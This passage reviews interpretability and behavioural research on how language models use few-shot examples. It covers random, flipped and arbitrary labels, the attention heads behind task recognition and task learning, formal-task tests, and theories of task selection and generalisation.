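Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an outside source lowered performance by 3–16 points in three of the four set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5–16 points with the direct method. Using more than eight examples hardly helped, whereas ordinary supervised training keeps improving with more data. These results fit the idea that a model uses examples mainly to identify what kind of text and answer to expect.

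The small effect of random labels is weaker evidence for cueing than it looks. Min and colleagues note that with the direct method, GPT-J and two of the other models were no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much on those datasets. The effect also depends on the choice of examples, since random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy considerably when the examples closely resembled the query.

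A more basic problem is that the labels were ordinary words. A model that understands a review can answer "positive" without knowing which examples had that label. The experiment shows that a model can do without the pairing between texts and labels, but it doesn't show whether the model can learn one. The test with random English words doesn't show this either, because Min and colleagues assigned those words to the texts at random, so there was no pairing to learn.

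### Flipped and unrelated labels

Yoo and colleagues responded in 2022 that correct labels matter more than these averages suggest. In 2023, Wei and colleagues used two kinds of prompt to separate the pattern in the examples from the usual meaning of the labels. In one, they flipped the labels, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". A model that relies on the usual meaning of these words will go against the examples. Only large models followed the flipped labels, while small ones largely ignored them. The other kind of prompt used labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", and *Beyond the Black Box* reports that sufficiently large models could even perform linear classification with them. Kossen and colleagues also concluded in 2023 that models do learn from the labels in a prompt, though not as a conventional learning algorithm would.

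Pan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that each side was describing part of the same behaviour. They distinguished task recognition, in which the model picks up the set of possible labels, from task learning, in which it picks up the mapping from texts to labels. They changed the labels in the examples to disable one and measure what remained.

These experiments date from the time of GPT-3 and its immediate successors. Gao and Gao repeated the flipped-label test on the Qwen3 models, released in 2025, and also described which heads are responsible.

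### What the examples add when the labels are words

Gao and Gao wrote prompts with twelve examples about four ordinary distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, question or statement, good or bad experience. They then changed only the two labels. One version used the natural words, such as "animal" and "food", and another exchanged them, so that every sentence about animals had the label "food". The correct answer is always the one the examples call for. If R is the part of the margin that follows the examples and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words, then:

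```
margin with natural labels   =  R + P
margin with flipped labels   =  R − P
```

R is half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. The table shows the results in nats for four sizes of base model (a model before any training to follow instructions).

| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, foo and bar | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
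| Margin, natural words | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, flipped words | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| R, from the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P, from word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two parts are about equal, so flipping the labels leaves it with no preference. In the largest, R is clearly greater, and the flipped label is on average almost three times as probable as the natural one. (The split assumes that the two parts simply add up, and that a model doesn't give the examples less weight when their labels look wrong.)

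These numbers also suggest why random labels reduced accuracy so little in Min and colleagues' 2022 tests. In the 4-billion-parameter model, random labels would cancel most of R on average, and the margin would fall from 5.4 nats to about 2.5. The model would still give the right word about twelve times the probability of the wrong one, so its accuracy would barely change. This can't be the whole explanation, because Min and colleagues tested older models with weaker margins, but it shows that accuracy can fall only slightly even when the pairing contributes a lot to the margin.

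The heads that produce R are the same kinds as with foo and bar, but there are more of them. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found 110 further heads whose removal affected the answer on prompts with natural labels. The heads with the largest effects put 40–70% of their attention on the labels that match the answer. They attend in much the same way on foo and bar prompts, but barely affect the answer there. Gao and Gao suggest that many more heads can move a word like "animal" to the logits than can move an arbitrary token.

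With these heads included, the circuit has 189 heads. Gao and Gao kept only these heads at the final arrow, together with the late MLP layers, and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their outputs on another prompt of the same kind. R fell by only 0.16 nats from 2.87, and the interval for the drop includes zero. When they instead kept 189 random heads from the same layers, R fell to zero.

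P depends more on other parts of the model. Removing the MLP layers outside the late group lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 nats with foo and bar. A few-shot answer with ordinary labels is thus the sum of what the model retrieved from the examples and what it would have predicted from the sentence without them.

Wei and colleagues' contrast between small and large models looks more gradual in these results. All four models have readers, brakes and a gate, but the relative strength of these components differs between models. Gao and Gao also counted the heads that suppress the meaning of the words, defined as heads whose removal raises P. The separate effects of these heads add up to 1.7 nats in the smallest model, then 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0 nats as the models get larger. Gao and Gao note that this total rises with the flipped-label margin. But they searched more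 than twice as many heads in the two larger models, so the jump from 2.1 to 3.6 nats may partly reflect the wider search. Four models are also too few to show that these heads cause the trend.

Training Qwen3-4B to follow instructions multiplied both parts by about 2.5, raising R to 7.30 nats and P to 6.75 nats. Their ratio stayed about the same, and flipping the labels still made almost no difference to the model. The 189 heads found in the base model still preserved 79% of R.

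### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads behind Pan and colleagues' two components. They started from the vectors that the model uses to compute each label's logit. These vectors span a small subspace, and each head gets two scores from what it writes at the final position:

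```
recognition score  =  length of the part of the output inside the label subspace

learning score     =  (push towards the correct label  −  average push towards the wrong labels)
                      /  recognition score
```

A head with a high recognition score makes the labels as a group more prominent. A head with a high learning score moves the output from the wrong labels in that group to the right one. Yang and colleagues scored every head on 50 prompts from each of seven classification datasets and took the top 3% by each score. Most of their results come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with eight examples per prompt.

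Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing the learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but the share of permitted labels by only about 10%, so the model usually still gave a permitted label but chose the wrong one more often.

They checked this by altering the prompts and then removing each type of head. Scrambling the letters of the example texts destroys the mapping from text to label but leaves the labels in place. On these prompts, removing the learning heads made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads was as harmful as before. When they replaced labels such as "negative" with arbitrary tokens such as "0", removing the recognition heads had little effect, while removing the learning heads lowered accuracy much as it had with ordinary labels.

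Yang and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples, the way researchers add function vectors. In classification, the recognition heads' output raised accuracy to its few-shot level, while the learning heads' output raised it less. The learning heads' output helped more with writing a short film review with a given sentiment, a task which has no fixed set of labels, as rated by a language model. In classification, a prompt without examples may therefore fail mostly because the model lacks information about which words count as answers.

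The evidence doesn't fully justify the names of the two groups. The learning score measures whether a head favours the correct label, not where the head got its information. The top learning heads attend mainly to the query, while the recognition heads attend more to the examples' labels. A head that attends only to "I like this movie" could favour "positive" because of what the sentence means, even without examples. With ordinary labels, a high learning score is therefore compatible with cueing.

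The test with arbitrary labels is better evidence, because the meaning of a review doesn't determine whether its label is "0" or "1". Removing the learning heads still hurt performance on that test, which might mean that these heads supply the class of the query, as two heads do in Qwen3-4B. Another head would then have to match that class to the examples.

Reader heads could do that matching and still end up on the recognition list. Suppose there are two labels with perpendicular vectors of length one, and compare three invented heads:

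| Head | Output towards correct label | Output towards wrong label | Recognition score | Learning score | Push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies both labels equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Reader | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Weak contrast | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.10 |

The reader head contributes by far the most to selecting the correct label. But the head with the weak contrast has the highest learning score, because dividing by the recognition score removes the effect of strength. A head that strongly copies the right labels, along with a few wrong ones, will rank high for recognition but only moderately for learning.

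Yang and colleagues report that the top tenth of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning, and conclude that induction heads mostly help a model recognise the label set. That may be right, but heads that copy the correct label more than the wrong one could produce the same rankings. The ablation doesn't separate the two explanations. An answer outside the label set always counts as wrong, so once most answers fall outside it, accuracy can't show whether the ablated heads also helped the model choose between labels.

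### What retrieval says about learning

The case for learning is clearest when the labels are arbitrary. Swapping foo and bar throughout a prompt reverses the model's preference without changing its weights, so the model must have got the pairing from the prompt. The reader heads carry part of this information to the answer. Few-shot performance therefore includes learning in the narrow sense of acquiring a new pairing, which lasts only as long as the prompt.

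de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, considers an objection to this. In ordinary training, a model encodes what it has seen in its weights, whereas in few-shot prompting it only conditions its next prediction on the text in front of it. But the model does make a record, in what it stores at the label tokens. The record is temporary, and whether a temporary record is enough depends on the definition.

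de Wynter uses a definition from learning theory that doesn't mention storage. A learner has learned a task if, with high probability, its error on new cases stays below a set limit, whichever distribution the cases come from. He argues that few-shot prompting can formally meet this definition, and that how well it does so in practice is a matter for experiments.

On such a definition, retrieval can be a kind of learning. Statisticians count nearest-neighbour classification as a learning method, although it works entirely by retrieval. Gao and Gao report finding no step that resembles fitting a rule or following a gradient, and conclude that in-context learning in their setting is retrieval. A model that works this way still learns under that definition, just as a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

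The measure of similarity almost entirely determines what a nearest-neighbour method can learn from a few cases. "The hotel lost our booking" and "The bread was stale and the tea was cold" share only the word "the". They are neighbours only because pretraining gave the model a feature that both sentences share. Pretraining also produced the query and key matrices that make the comparison and the heads that copy the label. So the existence of reader heads supports the claim that the prompt supplies a pairing, but it is not evidence that the prompt supplied the class distinction or the procedure for searching the examples.

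Finding reader heads in a model also does not show that the model learned any particular answer from the examples. On a prompt with natural labels, the model uses both the examples and the meaning of the words, and in the Qwen3 models the two contribute about equally. A researcher has to change the labels to find out how much of an answer depends on the examples.

Two other studies reach similar intermediate positions. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, 2025) concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation of the training text but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, 2026) presents a theory in which pretraining enables a model to generalise beyond the tasks it has seen. Examples then help it retrieve similar tasks, including some it can combine into more complex ones.

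### When no known feature separates the classes

If the model has no feature that separates the classes, as when the task is to classify words by whether they have an even number of letters, the writer heads have nothing to store, and more examples don't help. Gao and Gao found that opening the gate by hand didn't help either, which makes sense because a reader head that attends to the labels still can't identify the matching ones. They suggest training a simple classifier on the model's activations at the arrow before writing a few-shot prompt, to check whether those activations contain the class.

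A prompt can define a classification task that the model has not practised, as long as the model already encodes the difference between the classes. For example, some of Gao and Gao's prompts distinguish nonsense words by their endings, such as "kludom" and "tratak". The training data is unlikely to have included that task, but the model represents word endings, so the examples can select this feature and attach a label to it.

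Parity is an especially bad case for retrieval by similarity. The string 1010 has two zeros, an even number. Changing any one digit leaves one or three zeros, both odd. The strings most similar to the query therefore have the wrong label, so the model has to count to solve the problem. Adding examples to the prompt makes it more likely to contain one of these misleading neighbours.

de Wynter tested parity and eight other formal tasks on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, with up to 100 examples. The inputs were mostly strings of digits or arbitrary symbols, to keep the models from relying on what they knew about language. He also gave 5% of the cases the wrong label, so that a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%. The table shows the best average accuracy of the four models on five of the tasks, and the score of the best conventional classifier where he trained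 one.

| Task | Best average | Prompt that achieved it | Conventional classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 50 examples and the formal rule | 87% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 100 examples and an instruction tuned by the model | 95% |
| Is one half the reverse of the other? | 61% | 100 examples and step-by-step reasoning | 72% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path? | 77% | 100 examples alone | – |
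| What is the final balance of a vending machine? | 16% | 5 examples and step-by-step reasoning | – |

Most of these prompts also described the task, so their scores don't show what the examples taught. This applies to the parity result, where an instruction may have told the model to count. It applies even more to the 94%, because that prompt contained the rule itself. (The conventional classifiers had 2,000 training cases, so the comparison with them isn't like for like.)

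The path task is more informative, because its best prompt had no instruction. Average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. The question has two possible answers and the test sets were balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. De Wynter counted answers that were not in the required format as wrong, so a score of 9% means that most answers were in the wrong format. The rise from 9% to around 50% could therefore come from recognising what an answer should look like. The remaining 27 points are better evidence that the models learned something about paths.

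Two further results suggest that the examples provide information, but not always the information a learner would need. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but approached its usual level as he added examples, so the examples could make up for a meaningless instruction. But GPT-4o did at least as well on average when all the examples had the negative label, even though such examples can't show what distinguishes negative cases from positive ones.

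Accuracy also fell as the test cases became less like the examples, such as when the mazes were a different size. It fell most steeply for prompts with step-by-step reasoning. By de Wynter's definition, a learner should cope with such changes, so he concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. He found that average accuracy was highest with 50–100 examples, far more than the four to twelve used in most of the experiments on reader heads.

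All four of his models date from 2023 or 2024, and he left out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps by default. He expects reasoning models to do better on these tasks but to remain sensitive to changes in the test cases. None of the other studies discussed here tests the largest models of 2026 either, so it is uncertain how far the limits found at 3 or 4 billion parameters, or in GPT-4o, apply to those models.

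Some tasks fall between a new pairing and a new distinction. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports experiments with off-by-one addition, in which every sum is one too high:

```
4 + 3 = 8
3 + 2 = 6
6 + 0 = 7
1 + 0 =
```

The answer to 1 + 0 here is 2. The models' accuracy improved with every increase in the number of examples, up to 32. A reader head alone isn't enough, because copying an answer from an earlier line would give the wrong result in the test cases. Cueing a familiar task isn't enough either, because the answer to 1 + 0 in the training text is overwhelmingly 1. The models use the prompt to determine that they should both add the numbers and add one. This is more than attaching a name to a class, although the models could already do each step.

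### Choosing a task and generalising beyond it

The contrast between learning and cueing is sharpest if a model knows a fixed list of tasks, because the task in the prompt is either on the list or not. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) instead start from a continuous space of tasks, where each point is one task, such as a line with a particular slope. Pretraining covers a random sample of these points.

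In their theory, a model can go wrong on a new task by failing to identify the right point from the examples (task selection) or by performing poorly on tasks and sequences that weren't in its training data (generalisation). They prove a bound on the generalisation error that, over much of its range, shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve the bound.

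Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. If unusual tasks are fairly common in pretraining, the model is better at selecting the right task when the test tasks differ from the training ones, but it generalises worse when training data are limited. Azizian and Hasan checked these predictions on numerical sequences, so the theory has not yet been tested on a language model with a few-shot prompt.

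When the possible tasks vary continuously, identifying a task and learning it can be the same calculation. Suppose a model has trained on lines with slopes of 1.9 and 2.1, and a prompt gives it the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). To predict 8 for an input of 4, it has to work out a slope of 2, which was not in its training data. This could be described as selecting a member of a known family or as learning a parameter from data. The foo and bar prompt is similar. Its family is "sentences of one class get this label and sentences of the other class get that one", and the examples specify the classes and labels. A prompt whose points lie on a parabola, or whose labels depend on parity, requires a rule outside these families.

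How well a model does on a new member also depends on where it lies relative to the pretraining tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified attention layer that learns linear rules from examples, in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. One part of the error depends on the overall size of the test tasks, and another depends on how misaligned they are with the pretraining tasks.

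Adding more distinct pretraining tasks steadily lowers the error if the test tasks vary mainly in the directions that pretraining emphasised, but can raise it if they vary mainly in directions that pretraining neglected. Letey and colleagues found that the same measure of alignment also predicted the errors of ordinary nonlinear transformers trained on linear regression. They also show that pretraining on exactly the tasks a model will face isn't always best, because the model can learn a better general method from a different mix.
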